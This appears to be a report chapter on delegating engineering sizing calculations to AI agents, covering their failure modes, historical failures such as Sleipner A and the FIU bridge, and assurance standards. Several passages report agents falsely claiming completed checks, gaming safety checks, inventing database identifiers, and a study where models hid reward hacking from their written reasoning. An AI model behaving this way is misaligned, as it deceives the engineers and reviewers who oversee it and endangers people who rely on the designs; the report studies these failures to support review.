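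The fastest way to estimate the probability of failure, the first-order reliability method (FORM), uses a flat boundary to separate safe combinations of load and strength from those that cause failure. The choice of method matters because the real boundary is often curved, and FORM's flat one touches it at the most likely point of failure. Monte Carlo simulation takes longer but avoids this approximation, because it draws many random combinations and counts the failures.

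The system returned a result for all 20 test problems, with a median error of 3.8 per cent in the failure probability. For a bridge girder problem with a strongly curved failure boundary, however, the agent chose FORM and got a reliability index of 3.03, while the reference simulation gave 2.00. The run finished normally, even though its failure probability was too low by a factor of about 19. For an offshore platform, the failure probability was about eight times too low.

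Jeon and colleagues used 150 examples to train the agent that chooses the method, and it picked the right category for 13 of the 20 problems. Without this training, the same model got 8 right, all of them problems where FORM was suitable, even though its instructions explained when FORM fails. With only 20 problems, the improvement is not statistically significant, and the researchers did not test any leading commercial models. The preference for the quick, familiar method is still worth watching for, because the resulting answer tends to look normal. The error in the girder shows up only when someone runs a second method and gets a different answer.

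Agents also reuse memorised patterns or textbook solutions from similar problems without adapting them. In EngDesign, this caused 10 to 19 per cent of the errors. Gerstmayr and colleagues found that wrong values for rotational inertia, a body's resistance to being spun, usually came from choosing the wrong body shape. A thin ring has twice the rotational inertia of a solid disc of the same mass and radius, so using the formula for the wrong shape can put the result off by a factor of two.

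One of the redesign tasks set by Zheng and colleagues shows how such an assumption leads to other errors. The task lengthened a steel bar in an abutment cap, a concrete beam on the end support of a bridge, from 3,430 to 5,042 mm. In the designer's version, the cap is wider and skewed, so its corners are no longer right angles. GPT-6 Astra kept the cap rectangular. As a result, it calculated 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm for a second bar, left a third unchanged, and got every total wrong.

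When an agent borrows a solution from another problem, it often leaves out something unusual in the request, because the original problem did not contain it. The reviewer can mark where each requirement enters the calculation. If the request specifies a skew angle, an uncommon fluid or a high operating temperature that appears nowhere in the working, that is a strong warning of this mistake.

### Missing load cases and constraints

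A load case is one combination of loads that the structure must withstand, such as a hard landing with full tanks. Leaving one out usually makes the design lighter, and the results for the remaining cases are still correct. Sometimes nobody has stated the missing requirement, as when AutoDONE had no upper limit on pump head and ranked a far too powerful pump first. In other cases the agent is given the requirement but doesn't apply it. In EngDesign, about a third of the errors made by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were violations of constraints stated in the task descriptions.

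Agents seem especially likely to miss requirements that apply only under a condition. *EngiAI* (Molinari, Felten and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of seven specialised agents that optimises shapes, searches documents and controls a 3D printer, running it with four language models. On a beam design problem, proprietary models completed 96 to 97 per cent of the work on average, and open-source models with about 4 billion parameters completed 55 to 78 per cent. Instructions that required a choice between two courses of action were the hardest, with completion falling to between 20 and 53 per cent on an optics problem. The condition may not account for the whole drop, since the beam and optics problems also differ in other ways.

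Sizing rules contain many conditional steps. For example, a rule might require the engineer to add the pressure load to the flight loads if the cabin is pressurised. An agent that skips this step still gets a complete set of stresses, but they account only for the flight loads.

To find a missing load case, a reviewer can ask which case determines each main dimension. The reviewer can also change an input and repeat the run. If doubling the gust speed doesn't change the wing's weight, either another case determines the weight by a wide margin or the calculation contains no gust case. The stresses for each case will show which explanation is correct.

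A design reported as passing all checks may still fail requirements that the checks don't cover. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 16 open-ended design tasks, mostly for optical chips. GPT-6 Astra's designs met every rule on geometry, connections and operating limits in all 16 tasks, but only two came within 5 per cent of all their performance targets. The targets may have been very hard to reach, since the experts' reference designs had to satisfy only the rules.

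### Invented and superseded inputs

An agent may also make up an input it should have looked up. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, that answered questions about a factory. When asked about the bonding equipment, it searched the database for BOND-1, a station that did not exist. It took the empty result to mean that there had been no failures and reported excellent quality. In a controlled experiment with 72 calls to tools that accepted any text, the model invented 43 per cent of the identifiers it used.

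The same thing could happen in sizing with a materials database. An agent might ask for an alloy's high-temperature data under a name that the database does not contain, get an empty result, and conclude that the alloy needs no reduction in strength. The final report would look normal, but the record of tool calls would show that this conclusion followed an empty result. A program can quickly and automatically check whether each identifier is in the database.

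When a request is incomplete, somebody has to assume the missing values. The drone-wing request in *Engineering.ai*, for example, left out the gust speed. If the agent labels its value as an assumption, an engineer can correct it. The danger is that the agent lists a made-up gust speed among the requirements as if the customer had supplied it.

A superseded input is harder to question because it was once correct. The old value remains in earlier files and often in the agent's context window, where nothing marks it as out of date. In Zheng and colleagues' redesign tasks, GPT-6 Astra left 18 per cent of the outdated values unchanged and GPT-6.1 Sol left 19 per cent. Both models therefore identified most of what had to change, but they calculated only about half of the new values correctly.

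Suppose the team with the titanium tank raises its design pressure from 3 to 3.5 MPa. The wall must then thicken from 3.63 to 4.24 mm. If the agent updates the pressure in the requirements but keeps the old wall, the safety factor drops from 1.5 to 1.29. This kind of mistake usually shows up as two different values for the same quantity, or a total that no longer matches its parts. If every document has the same old value, only a comparison with the latest design decision will reveal the error. Revision control can make that comparison routine.

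### Reports of checks that never ran

Engineering reports normally say that someone has verified the result, and a language model can write that sentence even if no one did. Jeon and colleagues gave their 20 problems to a Gemma 4 model without tools, so it could not run code. For the buckling of a steel column, it still wrote "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values" and gave a failure probability almost nine times too high. For a containment structure, its answer was too low by a factor of more than 10,000. The median error of these unaided answers was 77 per cent.

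Agents with working tools also make false reports. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and reviewed 557 failed runs by four models. One recurring pattern included agents that claimed at the end of a run to have completed a step they never carried out. The tests covered operating procedures, not design calculations, but a design agent also has to keep track of which steps it has done.

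In EngiWorld, the strongest models failed mainly by declaring the task complete when the result was faulty. This happened in 74 per cent of the failed runs of Claude Opus 5, which had the best overall score (44.7 out of 100), and in 87 per cent of those of GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent reported that it had met all requirements, although the role it had given a mounting hole did not match the circuit board. Weaker models more often ran out of steps, so the user could at least see that the work was unfinished.

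A reviewer can tell from the record of tool calls whether the agent ran a check. The record should show the check's inputs and result, and that it ran after the last change to the design. An agent may run a valid stress analysis, then thin the wall to save mass and report the earlier result, leaving the final wall unchecked.

### Passing a check without meeting its purpose

Suppose an agent must deliver a tank with a safety factor of at least 1.5, and its first design reaches only 1.3. It can make the wall thicker, lower the design pressure, leave out the hot case, or use the breaking stress in place of the yield stress. Any of these could bring the calculated factor up to 1.5, but only the thicker wall makes the tank stronger. Researchers call using the other changes to meet the target specification gaming or reward hacking.

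This can happen without any intention to deceive. An agent told to keep working until the check passes will try changing whatever it can, and the limits and load cases may be as easy to edit as the wall thickness. The search by Brenner and colleagues that produced solar panels floating in mid-air exploited a similar gap. In AeroEval, shortening the mission let a design converge when it would otherwise have failed a requirement.

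An agent could exploit the page score in CivilCADBench, which compares a redesigned drawing with the designer's own version. Most of a page stays the same when a dimension changes, so an agent that returned the old drawing untouched would have scored 6.0 points more than GPT-6 Astra and 8.9 points more than GPT-6.1 Sol. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same as the untouched drawing because it changed fewer values. Zheng and colleagues therefore also count how many of the values that had to change are correct. This is a scoring weakness rather than a case of an agent loosening a safety limit, but a company that trained or selected agents by the page score alone would favour those that leave old dimensions in place.

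To detect gaming, a reviewer can compare the inputs used when a check first failed with those used when it later passed. If the dimensions stayed the same, something else must have changed: a limit, a load case, a material value or the fineness of the simulation mesh. The change may be legitimate, for example if the original limit was a mistake, but it still needs a stated reason and the responsible engineer's agreement.

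### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may not show how an agent got its number. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025), which reports research at OpenAI, describes a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks during training by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model often stated this plan in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements, it learned to leave them out but still cheated in many cases. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had improved much more than it had.

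These were programming tasks rather than engineering designs, and a model trained without such a penalty may reveal more. For this reason, Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong training pressure on written reasoning. But a user of a commercial model usually cannot tell how its developer trained it.

Written reasoning is still useful for finding errors. If an agent writes that it assumed room temperature, the reviewer can check that assumption. If it writes nothing about temperature, or writes that it allowed for the heat, the reviewer has to open the solver's input file to see which material strength the agent entered.

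## How a wrong size becomes a physical hazard

A wrong number in a sizing report can hurt people only once somebody builds from it. Before the machine is finished, several barriers, such as reviews and tests, should stop the error or limit its harm. The hot titanium tank shows how one bad input can get past all of them. It was sized with the material's room-temperature strength of 880 MPa instead of its strength at operating temperature, 620 MPa.

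### The route from error to hazard

The path to a hazard begins when someone accepts the wrong strength value. A review of the inputs should catch the error, but a reviewer may accept 880 MPa because it is the alloy's actual strength at room temperature.

Other teams then use the result. One designs brackets for a tank that is 15 kg per metre too light, and another uses the apparent mass saving to add equipment. Change control, the procedure for announcing and approving new values, should expose conflicts between teams, but a value that was wrong from the start doesn't trigger it because the value hasn't changed.

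The team also sets its margins relative to the wrong value. Suppose it fits a relief valve that opens at 3.3 MPa, 10 per cent above the design pressure. The valve would protect a wall of the correct thickness, which would not start to yield until 4.5 MPa. But the thin wall yields at 3.17 MPa when hot, before the valve opens.

Later, a stress engineer models the tank in detail, using better physics than the first estimate. This analysis is a weaker barrier than it should be if the engineer takes the alloy's strength from the same project file, because it then compares a more accurate stress with the same wrong limit. An independent check that covers this part and its inputs would find the error if it takes those inputs from a separate source.

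Finally, a load exceeds what the tank can carry. A pressure test should reveal the weakness before then, but this tank would pass a test done cold. If the test misses the weakness, safety depends on whether someone notices a bulge or a leak, whether another part can take over the load, and whether people are nearby when the wall fails.

Four well-documented failures followed parts of this route. In all four, people made the errors using conventional methods and software, without AI agents. The barriers that failed are largely the ones that projects now rely on to catch agents' errors.

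### Sleipner A: the error decided what people checked

Sleipner A is a gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea. Its first base was a hollow concrete structure 110 m high with a cluster of 24 cells. On 23 August 1991, the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering it into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall broke. Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, describes a loud bang, after which water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board got off unhurt.

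The wall belonged to a tricell, a small triangular space between neighbouring cells. The tricells were open at the top, so seawater filled them and pressed on their walls. The designers had calculated the forces with a finite-element model of 23,000 elements. The model underestimated shear, the force that makes one part of a wall slide past the next. Statoil, the field's operator, found that the calculated shear forces in the failed area were only 53 per cent of the correct values, as Oil & Gas Journal reported in *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991).

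A second error made the wall look stronger than it was. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, describe an analysis that two of them did for the firm that designed the structure. The design rules greatly overestimated how much compression along a wall helps it resist shear. By those rules, the wall should have held until the pressure reached that found under 120 m of water, but it failed at about 65 m. It needed to carry 70 m with a safety factor of 1.5, which required a strength of 105 m. Its actual safety factor was 65/70, or about 0.93.

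The base had to float, so the designers could not thicken every wall. They worked with low safety factors and specified outer walls of 490 mm instead of 500 mm. Such trimming is reasonable only if the calculated forces are right. They also stopped the stirrups, steel ties that resist shear, just below the place where the wall failed. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing the stirrups upwards would have let the wall withstand about 20 m more head of water. The wall would probably have survived the operation, though with a safety factor of only about 1.2.

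The project did have a manual check, but the software selected what engineers would check. It examined several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and picked out the critical ones. Because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, it did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls. An agent that ranks its own results and sends only the doubtful ones to a reviewer has the same weakness, because an error in a result can also keep that result from being reviewed.

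Formal quality assurance also missed the errors. Statoil concluded that internal controls at Norwegian Contractors and a subcontractor should have caught them, and that the project had done few independent evaluations of the main analysis. It also found that correct forces alone would not have produced a sound design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis and did not get one.

The evidence for this explanation is strong. The computer analysis at the University of Toronto predicted failure at a head of 62 m, close to the actual 65 m. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), the builder's investigation reached the same main conclusion, and tests of eight full-scale sections confirmed it.

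First-order sizing could have been a barrier here. Collins and colleagues argue that relatively simple hand calculations can supply most of the important design values, even for a complex structure, and that engineers should always do them to check the computer results. Ivar (1997), in a paper from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, likewise calls for better co-ordination between preliminary design and finite-element analysis, and for software that warns of likely errors. A separate rough estimate can expose errors in the detailed model, but the comparison is much less useful if the same agent produces both or copies one into the other.

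### S-80: a mass error found after eight years

Spain started its S-80 submarine programme in early 2004. In 2012, the project found that the boat was just over 100 tonnes heavier than planned, according to Revista Española de Defensa (2021), the defence ministry's magazine. The figure came from the weight book, a running record of the mass of everything on board.

A submerged submarine floats without rising or sinking only if it weighs the same as the water it displaces. To carry another 100 tonnes, it needs about 98 cubic metres more volume, unless the designers can save the mass elsewhere. A submarine that is too heavy can dive but may be unable to resurface.

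The weight book revealed the error before any of the boats went to sea, but only after years of work on the original hull. Army Recognition's *Navantia Completes the Lengthening of Four Spanish Navy S-80 class Submarines* (2015) cites a Spanish newspaper's account that the shipyard, Navantia, inserted a 10-metre ring into the hull of each of the four boats. At the sizing stage, the same change would have meant entering a new length and running the program again.

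The first boat is now 80.81 m long and displaces 2,965 tonnes submerged, according to the Spanish Navy's *Submarino Isaac Peral S-81*. The original design was 71 m long, and State of Connecticut's *EB Gets Contract To Help Lighten Spanish Sub* gives its submerged weight as 2,400 tons. Submerged displacement therefore grew by roughly five and a half times the reported excess. Other things also changed, including the planned crew, which rose from 32 to 40, so this ratio is not a clean measurement of a growth factor. It fits the general pattern that correcting a mass adds more mass.

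The best-known explanation for the error is that somebody misplaced a decimal point and no one checked the figures, a claim MercoPress (2018) attributes to a former Spanish official. Accounts from inside the programme are more complicated. In May 2013, the Secretary of State for Defence told parliament that Navantia had identified problems with both the weight balance and the propulsion system (Congreso de los Diputados, 2013).

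Carrasco Sandino (2019), in *Aplicación de modelos de ingeniería de sistemas a programas principales de armamento*, draws on ten years in the programme and points to the way Spain managed it. The old method set milestones but offered no tools for tracing requirements or solving design problems. Navantia declared the original programme unviable in 2012. The shipyard, the ministry and the navy then spent two years working out which requirements the design met. The later programme tracked 40,323 requirements in a single table. A misplaced decimal point might explain how an error got into the design, but poor tracking better explains why it stayed there so long.

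The weight error hurt nobody, but it caused delay and extra cost. The US shipbuilder Electric Boat reviewed the design under an agreement worth up to $14 million, and the navy had to overhaul an old submarine to cover the delay. MercoPress cites a press estimate that the cost of each boat almost doubled, to nearly €1 billion, though the programme had other problems too.

### The Florida bridge: two errors at one joint

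On 15 March 2018, an unfinished concrete footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing one worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. The span was 53 m long and weighed about 930 tons, according to *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019) by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the federal accident investigator NTSB, gives the probable cause as errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, in calculating the load on one joint and its capacity.

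At this joint, a sloping member met the deck near the north end of the span. It carried part of the bridge's weight down at an angle, so it pressed down on the deck and pushed along it towards the end of the bridge. Friction and the steel bars that crossed the joint had to stop it from sliding.

FIGG's computer models of the bridge gave very different values for the sliding force. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) each built a model with different software. All the values below include the load factors that the design rules require.

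| Calculation | Sliding force at the joint |
|---|---|
| FIGG's models used to size the joint | under 4.5 MN |
| FIGG's model of the complete two-span bridge | about 8.9 MN |
| The four FHWA models | 8.0 to 8.2 MN |

FIGG therefore already had a result that would have led to a much stronger joint. The NTSB could not determine why the designers used a lower result instead.

The capacity error came from using a high load multiplier where a low one was needed. The bridge's weight pushed the sloping member along the deck, but it also clamped the joint together, which helped hold the member in place. To be safe, a designer should assume a high weight when calculating the push (usually 1.25 times the weight) and a low weight when calculating the grip (usually 0.90 times). FIGG used 1.25 for both, which made its grip calculation unconservative, and its calculated capacity was about 20 per cent higher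 than the FHWA's.

Because the two errors compounded, a joint that exactly met FIGG's figures would have had about 45 per cent of the required strength. The design put 31 square centimetres of steel across the joint, but the FHWA's check indicated that it needed roughly 84 square centimetres more.

The NTSB concluded that this joint would have been too weak even if the builder had roughened the hardened deck to help the next layer of concrete grip. The surface was smoother than the design calculations assumed, which is a competing explanation, but FIGG's drawings did not call for roughening at this joint.

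Florida required an independent review of the design. The reviewing firm, Louis Berger, first offered to do the work for $110,000 in ten weeks, then agreed to the same scope for $61,000 in seven. It used a different program from the designer's, as an independent check should, but did not analyze the joints or the stages of construction. It still certified the plans, and later told investigators that the budget and schedule did not allow for those analyses. The state's transport department had never approved the firm for this type of work, although the department's website wrongly listed it as qualified.

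A crack opened at the joint on 24 February, as the builders removed the temporary supports and the span first carried its own weight. Over the next 19 days, cracks there grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers often accept in reinforced concrete. FIGG's engineer of record, the person responsible for the design, repeatedly advised that the cracks were not a safety concern.

On the day of the collapse, a crew retightened steel rods inside the sloping member, probably to clamp the joint together. Because the member sloped, this added about 1.6 times as much sliding force as clamping force. The truss had a single row of members, so no other part could carry the load when the joint failed. A calculation error had made the bridge weak, and its collapse was fatal because traffic was still running underneath, even though the university, the transport department, the builder, the designer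 and the inspection firm all knew about the cracks.

### MCAS: a safety assessment that outlived its input

The critical number on the Boeing 737 MAX was a limit in the flight-control software. When a sensor indicated that the main wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

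Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and it could act again after the pilots corrected its first movement.

Boeing kept the hazard rating it had given the weaker version of MCAS. For that rating, it had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement. The NTSB reviewed such assumptions in 2019 and found that Boeing's simulator tests had not included a false sensor reading, which also sets off several other cockpit warnings. An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

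False sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The accidents also had other causes, including a miscalibrated replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft.

The 0.6-degree limit was an outdated input, and software is well suited to finding such values in old files. But an agent that changed 0.6 to 2.5 in every document would only make the files consistent. Someone would still have to test whether pilots could cope with the stronger movement.

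### What agents could make worse

Faster design leaves less time to review each calculation unless the project adds reviewers. Suppose reviewers have 200 hours a week to check 100 calculations, or two hours each. If agents raise the output to 800 calculations, each gets 15 minutes, which is enough to read a summary but hardly enough to trace the material data. The Florida reviewer was under similar pressure when its fee and schedule shrank, and it dropped the part of the work that mattered. Faster design also lets other teams use a number before anyone has reviewed it.

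Polished output may add to the problem. An engineer's first estimate often looks rough, with round numbers and question marks in the margin. An agent can present an equally rough estimate as a finished report with load cases and plots, so readers may trust it too much. As Sleipner A showed, even thousands of computed checks offer little protection against an error they all share.

A shared model can also spread one error across many projects. Suppose 50 companies use agents to size a hot tank, and each agent has a 2 per cent chance of using the material's room-temperature strength instead of its strength at operating temperature. On average, one company gets the size wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more companies get it wrong is less than one in a million. If all the errors come from the same flaw in the same model, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 50 companies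 get it wrong. Real agents would fall between these two cases because their instructions, tools and random sampling differ.

A supplier or customer who repeats a calculation is likely to notice a mistake if the two companies' errors are independent, but if both use the same model, they may agree on the wrong answer. A single failure then also casts doubt on every design made the same way.

Shared methods could spread one error across many designs long before language models. The Sleipner designers used software developed for earlier platforms of the same type. When Sleipner sank, Norwegian Contractors was building another concrete platform, Draugen, for Shell. The sinking alarmed Shell but had few financial consequences for the company, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. After the second 737 MAX crash, aviation authorities grounded the whole type because every aircraft had the same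 flight-control function.

Agents may also leave fewer people who know where a number came from. Numbers can already be hard to trace without agents. FIGG's calculations contained so little detail that the FHWA could not identify the exact source of the load error. An agent's saved record of tool calls could be more complete than an engineer's notes, but an engineer who did the calculation can also answer questions in a meeting and notice when a new requirement has made an old assumption unsafe.

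The Sleipner project shows the value of people who understand the work. After the first base sank, fixing the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from the first platforms of this type 20 years earlier. They had finished the design and built most of the structure before the new computer results arrived. The new base was joined to its deck in April 1993, and gas production began that August. A company whose engineers had only approved an agent's sizing might not have been able to design the replacement by hand.

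### Whether agents could catch such errors

The case for agents is that many barriers fail because checking is slow and dull, and with agents it takes little effort. There is some evidence that agents can find human mistakes. In mechanism tests by Gerstmayr and colleagues, the best commercial model exposed about as many human errors as it made. The tasks were small and clearly described, so the result shows that the ability exists but is weak evidence of how reliable it would be on a large project.

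The Florida bridge is the most promising of the four cases for this argument. Two of FIGG's models differed by a factor of about two at the same joint. An agent, or even a simple script, could compare every model's result at every joint and list the large differences. Repeating this after each change would cost very little, so a cut in the review fee would be no reason to leave out the joints. On the S-80, frequent comparison of the weight book with the available buoyancy might also have exposed the excess weight earlier.

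Agents using the project's own software would probably have been less help with Sleipner A, because its results agreed with one another. They would have needed a different method, such as a hand calculation of the shear in the tricell wall. With MCAS, an agent might have found the outdated limit, but current models are unreliable at carrying a change through a design, as Zheng and colleagues' redesign tasks showed.

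These judgements also benefit from hindsight. An agent that flags a twofold difference between models will also flag many others that have harmless explanations, such as different stages of construction, and an engineer working through the list can miss the important one. Even a clear warning helps only if someone acts on it. In Florida, five organisations had seen photographs or reports of the cracks, and none of them closed the road.

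### Accidents involving agents

It is hard to tell from public records whether a sizing error by an agent has already contributed to an accident. Investigators usually establish which calculation was wrong, but to attribute the error to an agent they would also need to know how the designer produced the calculation. In the Florida case, they had the models and calculations from the designer, FIGG, but still could not explain why it chose the lower force.

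The delay between a sizing error and its consequences also makes safety hard to judge. Sleipner A took about three years to design and build. The S-80's excess weight became known eight years after the programme began. Beyond Aero's jet is not due to fly until 2029. Many machines that agents have helped to size have therefore not yet been exposed to the loads that would reveal an error, so even a clean accident record in 2026 would be weak evidence of safety.

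Trials can expose an agent's sizing errors early. AutoDONE ranked a far too powerful pump first in a test small enough to check by hand. In a larger plant, the same choice could have affected the pipework design, the valve ratings and the purchase order before anyone compared the pump with the requirement.

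## Deciding which sizing tasks to give an agent and how much proof to demand

A team can decide how far to rely on an agent before the agent starts work. The decision depends on what people will do with the number as well as on how good the agent is, since the same wing area can be a rough guess in one meeting and the basis for tooling in another. For each task, the team writes down its answers to four questions:

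1. What decision will the number feed?
2. What happens if the number is wrong and nobody notices?
3. Which later step would detect the error, and would it do so before the harm or the expense?
4. What proof must the team have before it uses the number?

The third question needs the most care, because a later step protects the design only if it can contradict the agent's result. The detailed analysis of the titanium tank could not, because it took the alloy's strength from the same project file the agent used. Timing also matters, because a flight test will reveal an undersized wing, but only after the company has paid for the tooling.

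The required proof depends on the second and third answers. If an error would waste a few days and a later step would reliably find it, an engineer can use the result after checking where the inputs came from and whether the result is plausible. If the error would be expensive, the team also needs a second calculation by a different method. If it could injure someone and no later step would reliably find it, the agent's number remains a proposal until an independent check has confirmed the method and every input. A team that cannot arrange that check should not delegate the task.

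The answers hold only for the stated use. People tend to reuse numbers from low-stakes work in high-stakes work, for example by copying a wing area from a concept study into a tooling request. Labelling each number with the decision it supports makes such reuse easier to notice.

### Three sizing tasks

Suppose an agent compares two aircraft that each carry 1,000 kg of payload and crew. Concept A is the 5,000 kg aircraft from the earlier example, with a fuel fraction of 0.25 and an empty fraction of 0.55. Concept B has fractions of 0.20 and 0.58, which give a take-off mass of 4,545 kg. The team will use the result only to choose which concept to study further. If B is heavier than estimated, the team will find out from later mass estimates, after some wasted work.

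The most useful proof here is a calculation of how large an input error would reverse the ranking. B loses its lead if its empty fraction is really 0.60, two percentage points above the estimate. Early estimates are often less certain than that, so the team should keep both concepts. If the agent has underestimated both empty fractions by two points, B is still lighter, at 5,000 kg compared with 5,556 kg. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on the inputs that differ between the concepts.

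In such a comparison, later work can catch only errors about the concept the team chose. If an error makes concept A look too heavy, the team drops it and nobody estimates its mass again. An engineer should recheck the rejected concepts that came close before the choice is final.

Fixing a wing area needs more proof because other teams will build on it. One common method sizes the wing for the stall speed, the lowest speed at which it can hold the aircraft up:

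S = 2W / (ρ × V² × C)

S is the wing area, W the aircraft's weight in newtons, ρ the air density, V the stall speed, and C the maximum lift coefficient, which measures how much lift the wing can produce for its size. For the 5,000 kg aircraft at sea level, with a stall speed of 45 m/s and a coefficient of 2.0, the area is 19.8 m². If the wing reaches only 1.8, it needs 22.0 m². With 19.8 m², the aircraft would then stall at 47.4 m/s. Landing speeds rise in proportion, so the brakes have to absorb about 11 per cent more energy.

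Wind-tunnel tests may reveal the shortfall, and flight tests measure the stall speed directly, so the error is unlikely to reach passengers unnoticed. But it can still be very expensive, so the team needs proof before it freezes the wing's shape. That proof consists of a lift coefficient from a second source, a calculation by another method, and a check of which requirement determines the wing area.

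Sizing the wall of a pressure vessel needs the most proof because, as with the titanium tank, a wrong strength value may go unnoticed both when the vessel is weighed and when it is pressure-tested cold. The formula takes a minute by hand, so the agent saves little time on the arithmetic. Nearly all the risk comes from using the wrong pressure, temperature, strength or safety factor, and an independent engineer has to look up all four. The agent may be more useful for checking the calculation, by searching the project's files for an operating temperature or strength value that conflicts with it.

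Even the safety factor can be specific to one aircraft. *FAA Proposes Special Conditions for HondaJet Echelon HA-480* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA has proposed a factor of 1.67 for the pressure vessel (the sealed cabin) of the Honda HA-480, a business jet meant to fly at up to 47,000 feet. The proposal is a special condition, an extra rule for a design that the general rules do not adequately cover. The US rules for large aeroplanes use 1.33 for cabin pressure loads up to 45,000 feet and 1.67 above that. An agent that applied the 1.33 factor from its training data to this jet would give the cabin about 80 per cent of the proposed strength. That training data also cannot include a condition that the FAA published after the model was trained.

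### Hazard classes and development assurance

Standards in several industries already require more proof when the risk is higher. These standards weren't written for language models used by engineers, so a team has to know which parts apply.

The US system-safety rule for large aeroplanes, § 25.1309, covers installed equipment and systems. Engineers classify each failure condition by its worst effect, and the guidance to the rule sets an allowable probability for each class. Engineers then assign a development assurance level using *ARP4754B* (2023), the standards body SAE's guidelines for developing civil aircraft and systems.

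| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | No calculation required | D |

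The probabilities suit parts that fail at random, such as pumps. But a wrong requirement or a flipped sign is in every aircraft from the first day and has no failure rate that a test could measure. *ARP4754B* relies on the rigour of the work to limit such development errors. At higher levels, the developer must do more to validate requirements, control changes and have other people verify the results.

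A wrong strength value from an agent is also a development error, so the severity scale transfers well to the second question of the procedure. The table's probabilities do not transfer, because they apply to each hour of flight, while an agent's error rate of 1 in 100 applies to each calculation. A team sizing a wing spar would also be using the scale by analogy, because § 25.1309 does not govern structural strength.

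If a catastrophe requires errors in two independently developed functions, *ARP4754B* allows the developer to assign level B to both, or level A to one and C to the other. By the same reasoning, a team can demand less proof of the agent itself if its work is checked independently. A second run of the same model does not count as an independent check, even if it takes different steps, because both runs may share the same mistaken assumption.

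An assurance level also depends on a process that people can plan and audit. An agent can take different steps on every run, so the record of one run is not evidence about the next. But the team can keep the approved inputs, required checks and human review the same on every run. It also needs to revisit the hazard rating when the use changes, which Boeing failed to do when it strengthened MCAS.

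### Tool qualification and tool confidence

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a software tool needs qualification when a team relies on it to skip or reduce work. A companion document, DO-330 (2011), defines five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the airborne software is and what the tool does.

| Software level | Tool's output becomes part of the product | Tool does a check, and the team drops other work as a result | Tool does a check only |
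|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The columns also apply to sizing because they classify a tool by its use. An agent that writes a wall thickness into a drawing belongs in the first column. An agent that only searches documents for conflicting values belongs in the last, as long as the engineers still do their own review. If they drop that review because the agent rarely finds anything, it moves to the middle column and the team needs more evidence for it, even though the software hasn't changed.

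For TQL-5, users define what they need the tool to do and show that it does this in their own working environment, which they can do without the developer's internal records. The stricter levels also require evidence of how the developer specified, built and verified the tool. A company that rents a language model cannot normally get this evidence, and training does not trace each of the model's behaviours to a written requirement. For the tank wall, verifying the output is therefore much more practical than qualifying the agent.

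Variation between runs is another obstacle to qualifying an agent. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, accepted only deterministic tools for qualification, because such a tool will repeat its tested output when given the same input. Test evidence also applies only to the version tested, so a vendor's update is a problem even for a deterministic tool. Pradas Gómez and colleagues therefore advise companies to fix the model version and to repeat the evaluation after any change to the model, instructions, tools or documentation. A vendor may withdraw the old version during a ten-year aircraft programme, so the plan has to include the cost of evaluating its replacement.

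ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, puts more weight on the chance of catching a tool's mistakes. The user first asks whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If so, the user estimates how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or detect the faulty output. If confidence in detection is high, the tool is assigned tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. Medium confidence corresponds to level 2 and low confidence to level 3. Both levels require evidence, such as tests of the tool or a review of how its developer built it.

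In the hot tank example, an agent would be at level 3 if nobody checked its strength value. If an engineer always compares that value with the one in a controlled database for the operating temperature, that particular error drops to level 1, because the mistake is much less likely to get through even though the agent has not improved.

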